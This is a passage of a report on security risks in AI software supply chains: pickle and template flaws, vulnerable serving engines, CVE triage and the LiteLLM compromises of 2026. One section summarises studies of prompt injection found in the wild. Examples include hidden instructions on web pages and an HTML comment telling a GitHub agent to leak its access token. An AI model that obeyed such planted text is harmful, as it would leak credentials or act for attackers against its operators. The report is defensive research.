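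The flaw is severe, but there is little sign that attackers use it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives it a CVSS score of 9.3 but an EPSS estimate of 1.2 per cent, and it was not in KEV in May 2026. The estimate may be low because an attacker first has to get someone to load a malicious file.

A more lasting remedy is for Marlow to insist on safetensors files, which hold only blocks of numbers and a header that gives each block's name, type, shape and position. But some models come with their own Python code. The Transformers library from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, will run this code if the developer sets an option called trust_remote_code. Safetensors doesn't protect against that code or against poisoned weights.

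### Templates and file parsers

A file that doesn't use pickle can still contain text that a library executes. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, stores the weights alongside settings such as the chat template. The template is a short text with placeholders that determines how the library combines the system prompt and the user's messages into one input. Chat templates use Jinja, a small language with loops, conditions and access to Python objects.

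The llama-cpp-python library used to process templates without restricting what they could access, so a malicious template could run commands on the machine that loaded the model. Version 0.2.72 fixed this flaw (CVE-2024-34359) by processing templates in a sandbox that blocks access to dangerous functions. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) mentions a project that was exposed to the flaw because it relied on an old library.

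The code that reads a model file can also have memory errors, especially if it is in C or C++, which don't automatically stop a program from writing beyond the memory it has reserved. For example, a file may include the length of a piece of text, and a parser may reserve memory based on that number without checking it. CVE-2024-23496 was a flaw of this sort in llama.cpp, the C++ program on which llama-cpp-python is built. A crafted GGUF file could make the parser write past its reserved memory, which often just crashes the program but can let an attacker run code.

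The fix is to check every length before using it. Marlow can also limit the damage from undiscovered parser flaws by first opening new model files on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

### Frameworks that run text as code

Langflow is a visual tool for building AI agents out of ready-made blocks, some of which contain Python code. One of its web addresses let users check whether their code was valid. The check ran parts of the code on the server and didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run commands on it. Version 1.3.0 fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login.

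Expel describes five more Langflow flaws with much the same cause. The software ran code or workflows without properly checking who was asking. In one, CVE-2026-55255, Langflow checked that a user had logged in but not that the workflow belonged to that user. Another, CVE-2026-33017, entered KEV on 25 March 2026, so attackers are known to have exploited it. Expel recommends an identity check before every function that executes code. It also advises isolating that code with the operating system's controls, because a library's list of permitted functions may have gaps.

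Other framework flaws are harder to separate from model behaviour. LangChain, a library for connecting models to tools and data, could treat specially structured text as one of its own saved objects (CVE-2025-68664). If an attacker used prompt injection to make a model produce such text, LangChain might reveal secrets when it loaded it. An analyst could reasonably classify this as a library fault or a model behaviour problem, because the model produces the text and the library loads it unsafely. Upgrading LangChain removes this danger, even if the model remains just as vulnerable to prompt injection.

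### Serving engines that trust network messages

A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on different machines, that constantly exchange messages. Many serving engines use a library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and loads it with pickle. Several engines used this function on network connections without checking who sent the messages, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

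Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how the mistake spread. Oligo's researchers first noticed it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in other projects. Programmers had copied whole files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another serving engine, begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

| Software | CVE | Repair at the time of Oligo's report |
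|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, which holds only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a cryptographic check on each message |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | None |

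Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working AI servers. Plenty of other software uses ZeroMQ too, so the count doesn't show how many AI servers were vulnerable. Oligo reports no attacks through the flaw. Marlow should upgrade vLLM and keep its ZeroMQ connections on the internal network. Blocking outside access helps even when no patch is available, as with Ray, which attackers exploited on a large scale.

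### What model-file scanners miss

A model-file scanner reads a file without loading it and looks for instructions that a legitimate model wouldn't need, such as a call to the operating system. Hugging Face displays results from scanners run by outside security companies. Such scanners catch crude attacks, but they rely on a list of known dangerous functions, so an attacker can evade them by disguising the call or using a function that isn't on the list.

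Some attacks also leave nothing suspicious in the file that the scanner reads. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, cite research on disguised pickle files that got past existing scanners, configuration files that run code while the model file stays unchanged, and backdoors built into the sequence of calculations a model performs. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* adds that harmful behaviour may appear only after a particular trigger. Scanners also flag harmless files. Developers have complained about this, and people who see many false warnings may start ignoring them.

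*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* examines what happens after a scanner raises a warning. Nguyen and colleagues searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1 per cent, in 5,040 repositories. One was a text-sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Other developers had trained 24 new models from it, only four of which had moved to the safetensors file format. The scanners hadn't checked most of the 24, so those unchecked models carried no scanner warning.

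The researchers then looked at how programs loaded the flagged models and found 533 places where code loaded a model with a pickle-type flaw in a way they considered unsafe. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer had omitted or disabled one. None of the common loading patterns checked where the file came from or whether its contents had changed.

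These figures measure exposure and don't count attacks. Hugging Face made the most referenced of the flagged models for automated tests, and a program that names a model may never run. Some of the 261 cases may also be safer than they look, because the total includes code that omits PyTorch's weights_only option, which has been on by default since version 2.6.0. Even so, a company that relies on scanners needs to make its own programs act on the warnings. Marlow could do this by refusing pickle files and recording the hash of each file it approves, so that its server loads only those files.

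### How many flaws are in the libraries

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. Some agents proposed labels and others criticised them. About 1.05 per cent of the CVEs (roughly 1,340) were conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, and 0.52 per cent (roughly 670) involved adversarial AI, meaning attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injection and data poisoning.

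Because these shares are so small, even a low error rate in the sorting would change them a lot. If the agents mistook one in 500 ordinary CVEs for an AI-related one, about 250 of the roughly 2,000 that Maugeri counted would be mistakes. The definition of "AI-related" may matter even more. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues' report for the security company Trend Micro, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, more than Maugeri found in nearly five years. It probably includes many products that Maugeri's agents treated as ordinary software.

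In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) listed the Python packages used in the public code of 52 open language models and found 890 known vulnerabilities in those packages. Of the 33 projects with a file specifying package versions, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version. The median vulnerability had existed for 56.2 months before it was disclosed, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

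The most common type, with 262 cases, was denial of service, in which an attacker can crash a program or make it unusably slow. Memory errors were also common, including 62 out-of-bounds reads or writes and 53 buffer overflows. Only 29 of the 890 flaws allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code, but nine of those were critical. Most of the flaws in a raw count would therefore interrupt Marlow's assistant without exposing any customer's data.

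The study describes research code better than it does running services. TensorFlow, an older machine learning library, accounted for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021. Together with two general-purpose packages, Django and Ansible, it accounted for 71 per cent of all the vulnerabilities in the study. A company that uses none of the three would have a very different list. Liu and colleagues also counted a project as vulnerable if its permitted range of package versions included any vulnerable one, although a fresh installation would normally pick the newest version in the range.

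### What developers report

Formal vulnerability records leave out most of what developers discuss about security. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen and colleagues collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and related GitHub projects and trained a classifier to find those about security. It found 312,868, of which only 320 linked to a CVE. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 13 per cent of the discussions it selected were not about security, but that error is far too small to explain the gap.

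They then read 753 of the security discussions closely and recorded every problem and solution that developers mentioned.

| Where the problem lay | Times developers raised a problem | Times they gave a solution |
|---|---|---|
| System and software, such as crashes and unsafe file loading | 945 | 369 |
| Outside packages, services and tools | 339 | 289 |
| Model inputs and outputs | 164 | 33 |
| Data, such as leaked personal information | 77 | 6 |

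By this measure, 84 per cent of the problems were in software, packages or services. That share slightly overstates the case for treating AI systems as ordinary software, because it includes problems that few attackers would find useful. The largest group, with 325 mentions, consisted of incompatible files and packages that made programs crash or behave unpredictably. Without this group, the share falls to 80 per cent.

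The sample also comes from places where developers discuss code, and a company whose chatbot obeyed a hostile email would have little reason to report it on a library's public page. The difference in solutions is perhaps more informative. Developers who raised a problem with a package could often name an update, while those who raised a problem with a model's answers seldom had anything to suggest.

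### Which library flaws attackers use

Attackers ignore most published flaws. Expel, a security vendor, tracks more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs in products from 50 suppliers and reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2 per cent, or about 50. Its broad definition of evidence includes observed attacks, published demonstrations and changes in EPSS scores, which are only predictions. The number of flaws that attackers have used may therefore be well below 50, unless many attacks went unnoticed.

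Another reason to treat the figure cautiously is that it may partly reflect how many flaws Expel decided to write about. Expel gives details for ten products. Nine of them have exactly three CVEs with evidence of exploitation, and Expel chose to profile three for each. The tenth, Langflow, has six, and Expel profiles all six. Across the ten products, this makes 33 CVEs out of 770, or 4.3 per cent, which is very close to the headline figure.

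The individual cases are more useful than the percentage. Most of the flaws Expel highlights let an attacker run code or commands, and several are in software that people often leave open to the internet without a login. Attackers can search for such servers automatically and attack each one the same way. Marlow would learn more from checking whether outsiders can reach its gateway than from counting the CVEs in its packages.

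### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

For years, most evidence about prompt injection came from researchers' demonstrations, which show what is possible but reveal little about how often anyone tries it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition and describes its results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are, because contestants knew more about their targets than real attackers usually would. Three groups have since searched public text for injections that people planted on their own initiative.

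Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. They found about 3,300 more with search engines that index servers. Site owners had placed about four-fifths of the injections found in the archive. Many wanted to keep AI systems away from their content, detect them or waste their time. The most common wording told the reader's model to return random numbers.

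The injections rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise affected pages in 5,200 trials. Some smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8 per cent of trials when given a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure, which presumably helped the models tell the hidden text from the article. The summarising models had no tools to misuse, so the trials don't show what an agent with mailbox access would have done.

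In April 2026, Google described a similar search of web archives. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of instructions to steal data or delete files. The malicious instructions were crude, and Google saw no sign that attackers had widely adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't say how many cases this involved, and its search left out most social media.

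GitHub is a better place to look for serious attacks, because many projects there have agents that read messages from strangers and hold valuable credentials. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, code proposals and comments, mostly from June to September 2026. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents, so the search didn't depend on particular phrases. Two language models narrowed the results, a program removed text from projects' own templates, and the researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

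The study found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. The second model had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but the review confirmed only 32 of them. Two-thirds of the hidden text addressed to AI came from projects giving instructions to their own agents.

There were few attacks, but many were tailored to their targets. More than half targeted an agent that the project itself ran, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied how it worked. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets. One of these was hidden in what looked like an ordinary bug report for Google's Gemini command-line tool. The text posed as a maintenance notice and instructed the duplicate-detection agent to copy its access token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

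Sixteen others were attempts to make an agent act for the attacker's benefit. Eleven came from a single account whose owner wanted agents to "star" and follow its projects. In another, somebody asked a coding agent to add a command to a small game bot and hide a million-point bonus for the person who had requested it.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models standing in for the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them. None of the attacks worked once the researchers removed HTML comments, the hidden notes that carried the instructions, before passing the text to the models. Removing the comments takes only a few lines of ordinary code, but an attacker could respond by writing the instructions in visible text.

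The GitHub study is the best evidence so far that people are attacking agents with prompt injection and putting some effort into it. It doesn't show whether any of the 43 attacks succeeded at the time, and it leaves out visible instructions, private projects and attempts clearly labelled as security tests. Most importantly for Marlow, none of the three searches covers email. An attack on a public page has to work on whichever model reads it, but a fraudster can email one company, study the reply and try again, and no outside researcher will see the messages.

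### Why CVE counts favour one answer

Maugeri's two-to-one ratio of library flaws to model flaws covers only flaws that received a CVE. If half of all library flaws got a CVE but only a tenth of flaws in model behaviour did, the 1,340 recorded library flaws would imply a total of about 2,700, and the 670 recorded model flaws a total of about 6,700. Flaws in model behaviour would then be two and a half times as common as library flaws, despite being half as common in the CVE list. Nobody knows the true recording rates, so a company can't use the ratio to decide how to divide its effort.

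The rates probably differ. The CVE rules normally exclude ways around an imperfect filter, and OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that only 64 per cent had any channel for reporting vulnerabilities, while 18 per cent explicitly mentioned flaws specific to AI. Their policies excluded problems with AI features more often than any other kind. If a company doesn't accept such reports, the flaws can't enter a public record through it.

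The records of library flaws are also incomplete. When Oligo described the ShadowMQ mistake, four projects had a CVE each for it, but SGLang had none. A count of CVEs would show four flaws, although it was one mistake repeated in six programs. Counts also depend on how carefully a library is examined. TensorFlow's developers fixed 117 low-severity vulnerabilities in one release, which made their library look much worse than those that had received less scrutiny.

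A CVE records a flaw, whether or not attackers ever use it. One flaw in software that thousands of companies leave open to the internet may do more harm than a hundred that attackers never use. The record of actual break-ins supports fixing exposed libraries first. Attackers have taken over Ray clusters, exploited Langflow and compromised LiteLLM itself, whereas the prompt injections that researchers have found in public were mostly weak. But this record may undercount prompt injections, because people who find a hijacked server usually know that a break-in has occurred, while a refund triggered by an injected email looks like any other refund.

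### Data that would settle the question

For each way in, Marlow needs to know how often attackers try it, what share of attempts succeed and how much each success costs. Multiplying the three gives the expected yearly loss. Suppose attackers probe Marlow's exposed libraries four times a year, with a 5 per cent chance of success each time and a loss of £200,000 if they get in. The expected loss is £40,000. Suppose Marlow also receives 500 injected emails a year, and 1 per cent of them produce a £200 refund. The expected loss from injection is £1,000. But if one in twenty of the successful emails also exposed customer records, at a cost of £200,000 each time, that loss would rise to £51,000 and injection would become the higher priority.

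Nobody has published real figures of this kind for a representative group of companies. Insurers and firms that investigate break-ins could produce them by recording how each attacker first got in, using the same categories for every case. They would have to allow more than one category per case, because an attack like the LangChain one uses both a model's behaviour and a library flaw. They would also need to record how many AI systems each customer ran. Otherwise, a rise in prompt injection might mean only that more companies had started using agents.

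Investigators could fill in such a form only if the systems kept suitable logs. Marlow would have to save each tool call and the text the model had read before it. It would also have to compare a random sample of refunds with the emails behind them, because checking only refunds already questioned would miss frauds that nobody had noticed. The logs would contain customers' messages, so Marlow would need to limit who could read them and how long it kept them.

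Researchers could compare the two kinds of weakness more directly by setting up a few hundred decoy companies, each with a working assistant, a public email address and invented customer records. Half would run an outdated library that outsiders could reach, and the other half would have fully patched software but a model that obeyed some injected instructions. They could then record how many attackers found each weakness and what they took. Automated attacks would probably dominate the results, since few people would spend a week studying an unknown company. To learn about patient attackers, researchers would still need the records of real companies that had lost money.

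## Which library updates to install, and how fast

Until somebody publishes such figures, Marlow has to do without them when it decides each week which library updates to install. More flaws are now reported than its engineers could examine, and an update that fixes one flaw may occasionally contain malware.

### More flaws than NIST can analyse

The number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI and finds that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of the flaws.

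NIST used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE record in its vulnerability database, NVD. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to do this for every record. Submissions grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind.

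Since 15 April, NIST has given priority to flaws listed in KEV, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a US executive order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). It aims to analyse KEV entries within one business day (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Other new records and the backlog of unanalysed records from before March 2026 stay in the database without the extra details unless someone requests them by email and NIST has time to add them.

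A new flaw in Marlow's agent framework could easily fall outside all three groups until attackers start using it, and a scanner that depends on NVD's product lists might miss it. This is less of a problem for open-source packages than for commercial products, because projects such as LiteLLM publish their own advisories listing the affected versions, which many scanners use directly. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. Microsoft and NVD scored EchoLeak differently, but under the new policy most flaws will have only the supplier's or finder's score.

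### Whether volume is risk

The CVE Program held an online forum on 30 July about using AI to find vulnerabilities, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before, including more duplicates and false alarms. A minority said they had noticed no real change.

Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, which analyses vulnerability data, argued at the forum that nobody should treat the growth as a catastrophe. CVE is a system for naming flaws, and its list is growing partly because more organisations look for and report them. Another speaker, Robert Hansen, argued that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers use, so defenders should look at which flaws are exploited instead of how many are published.

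This is good advice about what to fix first, but VulnCheck's figures are less reassuring than Hansen's argument. If the number of flaws doubles while the exploited share stays near 1.4 per cent, attackers are using twice as many. Marlow can still ignore most of the list, but it may face more emergencies.

Chris Nims of Capital One, a US bank, thought that teams spend too long on ranking flaws. Engineers can take longer to decide whether a flaw is exploitable than to fix it. About 80 per cent of the AI-written fixes Nims discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. Spending less time on ranking suits a company that releases software often and has good automated tests. Marlow mostly installs other people's fixes, so it also has to consider whether the new version is safe.

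The CVE Program's pilot for AI labs is meant to produce useful records from the large number of findings. It runs for an initial six months. Its conditions are stricter than the ordinary rules: a person must validate each finding, and the lab must supply reproducible evidence. The lab should also propose a fix or another remedy where feasible, unless the maintainer has asked it not to. If a supplier isn't a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), the lab must contact it first but may publish a record after 72 hours if no other CNA has published one.

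Three days is very little time for a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings. Under the pilot, labs should avoid exposing flaws before a fix exists, but there is no minimum time for repair. Marlow may benefit most from the pilot's request for information about the conditions an attack needs, because its engineers would not have to work them out.

### Ranking step by step

Marlow's engineers start with exposure, meaning who can send data to the vulnerable program. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the cloud security company Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. Updating LiteLLM doesn't fix this, so an operator should check it before any CVE. Wiz also found a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, that let an attacker open a session on one of the gateway's interfaces with a made-up token, and confirmed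 that hundreds of public gateways were vulnerable. The same flaw is less urgent on a gateway that only Marlow's own servers can contact, although an attacker who had already broken into the office network could still use it.

The engineers then check whether the vulnerable code runs in Marlow's installation. LiteLLM rated CVE-2026-35030 critical because it lets attackers get past the login, but it affects only gateways with an optional type of login token switched on. An engineer can rule it out by checking one setting. By contrast, CVE-2026-42208 is an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks gateway keys, and nearly every installation runs that code.

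The question is harder to answer when the flaw is in a package that another package installed. Some tools trace which functions call which, but Python programs can choose a function while they run, so the trace may be incomplete. A VEX from the supplier of Marlow's agent framework can make this tracing unnecessary, but it covers only the framework as the supplier ships it, so it wouldn't apply if Marlow's own code called the flawed function.

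The next factor is evidence of attacks. A flaw that is exposed, reachable and listed in KEV goes to the front of the queue. Absence from KEV is weak evidence of safety, because someone has to detect an attack before the flaw can be listed. For flaws that aren't in KEV, EPSS helps to separate likely targets from unlikely ones. EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be attacked anywhere in the world, so a score of 30 per cent doesn't mean that Marlow has a 30 per cent chance of an attack.

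The engineers should consider severity last, as a measure of what Marlow would lose, and judge it from the vulnerability's description as well as its CVSS score. At the July forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, especially when someone asks a model for a number instead of having it assess each part of the CVSS formula. A second score from NVD is one check on this, but NVD now provides one less often.

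Suppose a scan at Marlow finds these three flaws, with invented scores.

| Flaw | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV | Who can reach it | Does the code run? | Marlow's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine runs code from a crafted network message | 9.8 | 0.4% | No | Nobody outside one internal server | No, the feature is off | Next monthly update |
| Agent framework runs code from a crafted document | 8.8 | 6% | No | Anyone who emails Marlow | Yes, on every attachment | This week |
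| Gateway reveals stored keys | 7.5 | 40% | Yes | Anyone on the internet | Yes, on every request | Today |

Ranking these flaws by CVSS score alone would reverse the order in which Marlow should fix them. If Marlow tested and installed one update a week, it would first fix a flaw in a feature it doesn't use and leave its keys exposed to known attackers for two more weeks.

The method doesn't account for attackers combining flaws, a weakness that Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys raised at the forum. Wiz found a second LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-59821, that let a logged-in attacker run code with full control of the machine through the gateway's custom guardrails. It leads to a complete takeover on a gateway that accepts a default key or has another flaw that lets attackers past the login, yet an engineer considering it alone might reasonably rank it lower because it requires a login.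 Marlow should therefore rank flaws in the same program together.

Updates are usually released for a whole program, not for each flaw. In the spring of 2026, upgrading LiteLLM from 1.82.6 to 1.83.7 would have fixed CVE-2026-35030, CVE-2026-42208 and a command injection flaw that required a valid gateway key. Nims's advice works well in such cases, since there is no point in debating which flaw to fix first.

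### The case for updating at once

Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, by comparing the old code with the new and asking an AI model what the change does. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) write in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that LiteLLM used to see attacks follow its advisories, but now assumes they follow its releases. If that is right, a company that waits for the advisory before updating could be attacked first.

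LiteLLM acted on this assumption in October. It had found a flaw that let anyone who could reach certain gateways become an administrator without logging in. In some configurations, an administrator could then run code on the server. The flaw affected only installations with a paid enterprise licence, so LiteLLM gave those customers a fixed version through a private registry on 6 October and kept the details secret until 27 October.

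The secrecy lasted three weeks, a week longer than planned, because LiteLLM struggled to make sure that every affected customer knew about the fix and had installed it. That is a long time for an update that customers could simply download, especially as these were paying customers whom the company was trying to contact individually. Most users of an open-source library have no such relationship with its maker.

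LiteLLM has since opened a permanent private registry for fixes to its most severe flaws. The October flaw didn't affect users of the free version, but a later one might, and they could remain exposed while paying customers installed the fix. In October, LiteLLM was still considering how to include free users.

The evidence for installing updates quickly is weaker than the argument for it. Jensen and colleagues give no figures for how soon attacks followed any of LiteLLM's releases. Participants at the CVE forum reported that AI helps people write working attacks faster, and KEV shows that attackers exploit AI tools such as Langflow, but Marlow can't derive a deadline in hours from either source. Marlow would still be reckless to assume that it has a week to install an update, at least for a program that anyone on the internet can reach.

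### March: a security scanner leads to malware

LiteLLM's two supply-chain compromises of 2026 are the strongest argument for waiting to install updates. The first started with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code before each release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three mistakes that let the attack on Trivy reach LiteLLM's users. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, so it picked up a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM, which the compromised scanner could read.

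At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used a stolen key to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. They uploaded version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Integrity360, a security company. The official source code contained no malware because the attackers had bypassed the normal release process.

Both versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.7 did so only when a program loaded the affected part of the package. Version 1.82.8 was worse because it included a type of file that Python runs whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

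That file also exposed the attack, because a bug made it launch endless copies of itself, which crashed a machine at FutureSearch. Researchers there discovered the malware at 11:48. Less than an hour later, the attackers flooded the public report with spam and used a stolen maintainer account to close it as "not planned".

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry. People and automated systems downloaded the versions more than 119,000 times in that period. PyPI estimates from this that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the latest version.

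The number of downloads overstates the number of victims, since a single company's build system may download a package hundreds of times a day. But the attack did cause harm, which was slow to appear. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malware might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, and TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* described large amounts of leaked data. Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the attack.

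The attack did not affect LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the gateway and everything it needs, because the image used fixed version numbers. After the attack, LiteLLM replaced its keys, separated the steps of its build system, began signing its Docker images and planned to use short-lived publishing credentials. It also paused new releases until 30 March, which would have delayed any security fix.

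### October: an official release with malware inside

The second compromise began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository without noticing that it contained an administrator's key to an internal system for running coding agents. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), a colleague deleted the file about three hours later and noted that the key needed revoking. Nobody revoked it, and the file remained in the repository's public history.

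An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after LiteLLM exposed it. The agent system needed access to GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, so that agents could propose changes. But the token it stored belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and wasn't limited to particular repositories or actions. The attacker used it to extract more secrets from the build system, including the tokens of two engineers.

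The attacker then changed the release process to allow it to build LiteLLM from a copy of the code under a lookalike account name. GitHub rejected the change at first because it lacked the required review, but the owner's token could override that rule. Releases normally required approval from a special account on a device locked to LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this requirement to let any two engineers release an update, because it was publishing fixes more often than usual. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

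The pressure to publish fixes quickly had therefore weakened one of the protections against a malicious release. Jensen and Wang point out that this may have made little difference, since the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the requirement.

LiteLLM 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI and as a Docker image at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. The PyPI copy became unavailable at 13:23, but the Docker image stayed up until 14:20 while staff woke the colleagues who had access to that registry. The first public alert from Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) came at 13:41, so anyone relying on such alerts would have heard only after PyPI had acted.

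The malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 stole credentials and installed a backdoor, and both components ran every time Python started (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, which criminals do so they can run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

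| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | Compromised security scanner read the publishing keys | Exposed key that nobody had revoked |
| How the malware reached PyPI | Direct upload, outside the official process | LiteLLM's own release process |
| Time available on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker image | Safe | Compromised for about 2 hours 40 minutes |

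In May, attackers also published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package, as part of a campaign that affected more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing the package. Removing packages that a program doesn't need reduces its exposure to such attacks.

### What a day's delay prevents and what it costs

A company that waited one day before installing any new version would have avoided both LiteLLM compromises, because the malicious versions were gone within three hours. However, waiting also delays real security fixes by a day.

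Suppose Marlow's gateway server rebuilds itself once a day at a random time and always installs the newest LiteLLM from PyPI. In March, the malware was available for 2.53 hours, so the chance of installing it was 2.53 ÷ 24, or about 11 per cent. In October, it was available for 1.72 hours, which gives a chance of about 7 per cent. Over the year, Marlow would have had about a 17 per cent chance of installing at least one malicious version, and no chance if it had waited a day before installing each new release.

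Suppose LiteLLM also releases five fixes a year for serious flaws that attackers could exploit at Marlow. If a break-in does the same harm either way, waiting an extra day stops being worthwhile once the chance of an attack during that day exceeds about 3.6 per cent for each flaw, since 1 − (1 − 0.036)⁵ ≈ 0.17. The chance is probably far lower for a gateway that only internal servers can reach, so Marlow should wait in that case. It could well be higher if the gateway is open to the internet and attackers are already scanning for the flaw.

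The calculation uses the year in which attackers compromised LiteLLM twice. Most libraries had no malicious release in 2026, so waiting to update them has less benefit, and a less urgent fix can justify an exception.

A new version can cause problems even if it contains no malware. LiteLLM reports that versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke a feature that saves money by reusing earlier input to a model, and some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. In September, version 1.100.0 exhausted the memory of one customer's servers and caused thousands of failed requests. Waiting a day to install wouldn't have avoided the spending problem, which took six days to fix. To catch it, Marlow would have needed to try the new version on part of its traffic and monitor spending.

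### Waiting by default, with exceptions

Marlow can set its package installer to ignore any version less than a few days old. PyPI gives three days as an example, and the common Python installers now support such a rule. The rule works best as a machine-wide setting, because it then also covers packages that an engineer installs in a hurry.

The rule needs an exception for urgent fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. That is sensible, but a new version number or an attacker's note that the release "fixes a security issue" should not be enough to skip the wait. An engineer at Marlow could approve an exception when a published advisory names the fixed version and the flaw is exposed and reachable. The exception should apply only to that version, because someone who turned off the waiting period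 and asked for the latest LiteLLM might get a newer, malicious version instead of the fix.

This arrangement fails when a release contains an unannounced security fix. If LiteLLM is right about how attackers now work, attackers can find the flaw by examining the new code, while Marlow's tools treat the release as routine and wait. Private early access solves this for customers who have it. Others could ask an AI model to check each new version for unannounced security fixes and suspicious code.

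Marlow can often reduce the danger without installing anything. It could block outside access to the gateway for a day, or turn off the feature that contains the flaw. Clerks working from home might lose the assistant until the next morning, but that is much less harmful than losing the keys. When such a measure is possible, Marlow can examine the new release before installing it, without leaving the flaw exposed in the meantime.

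### Fixed versions, hashes and signatures

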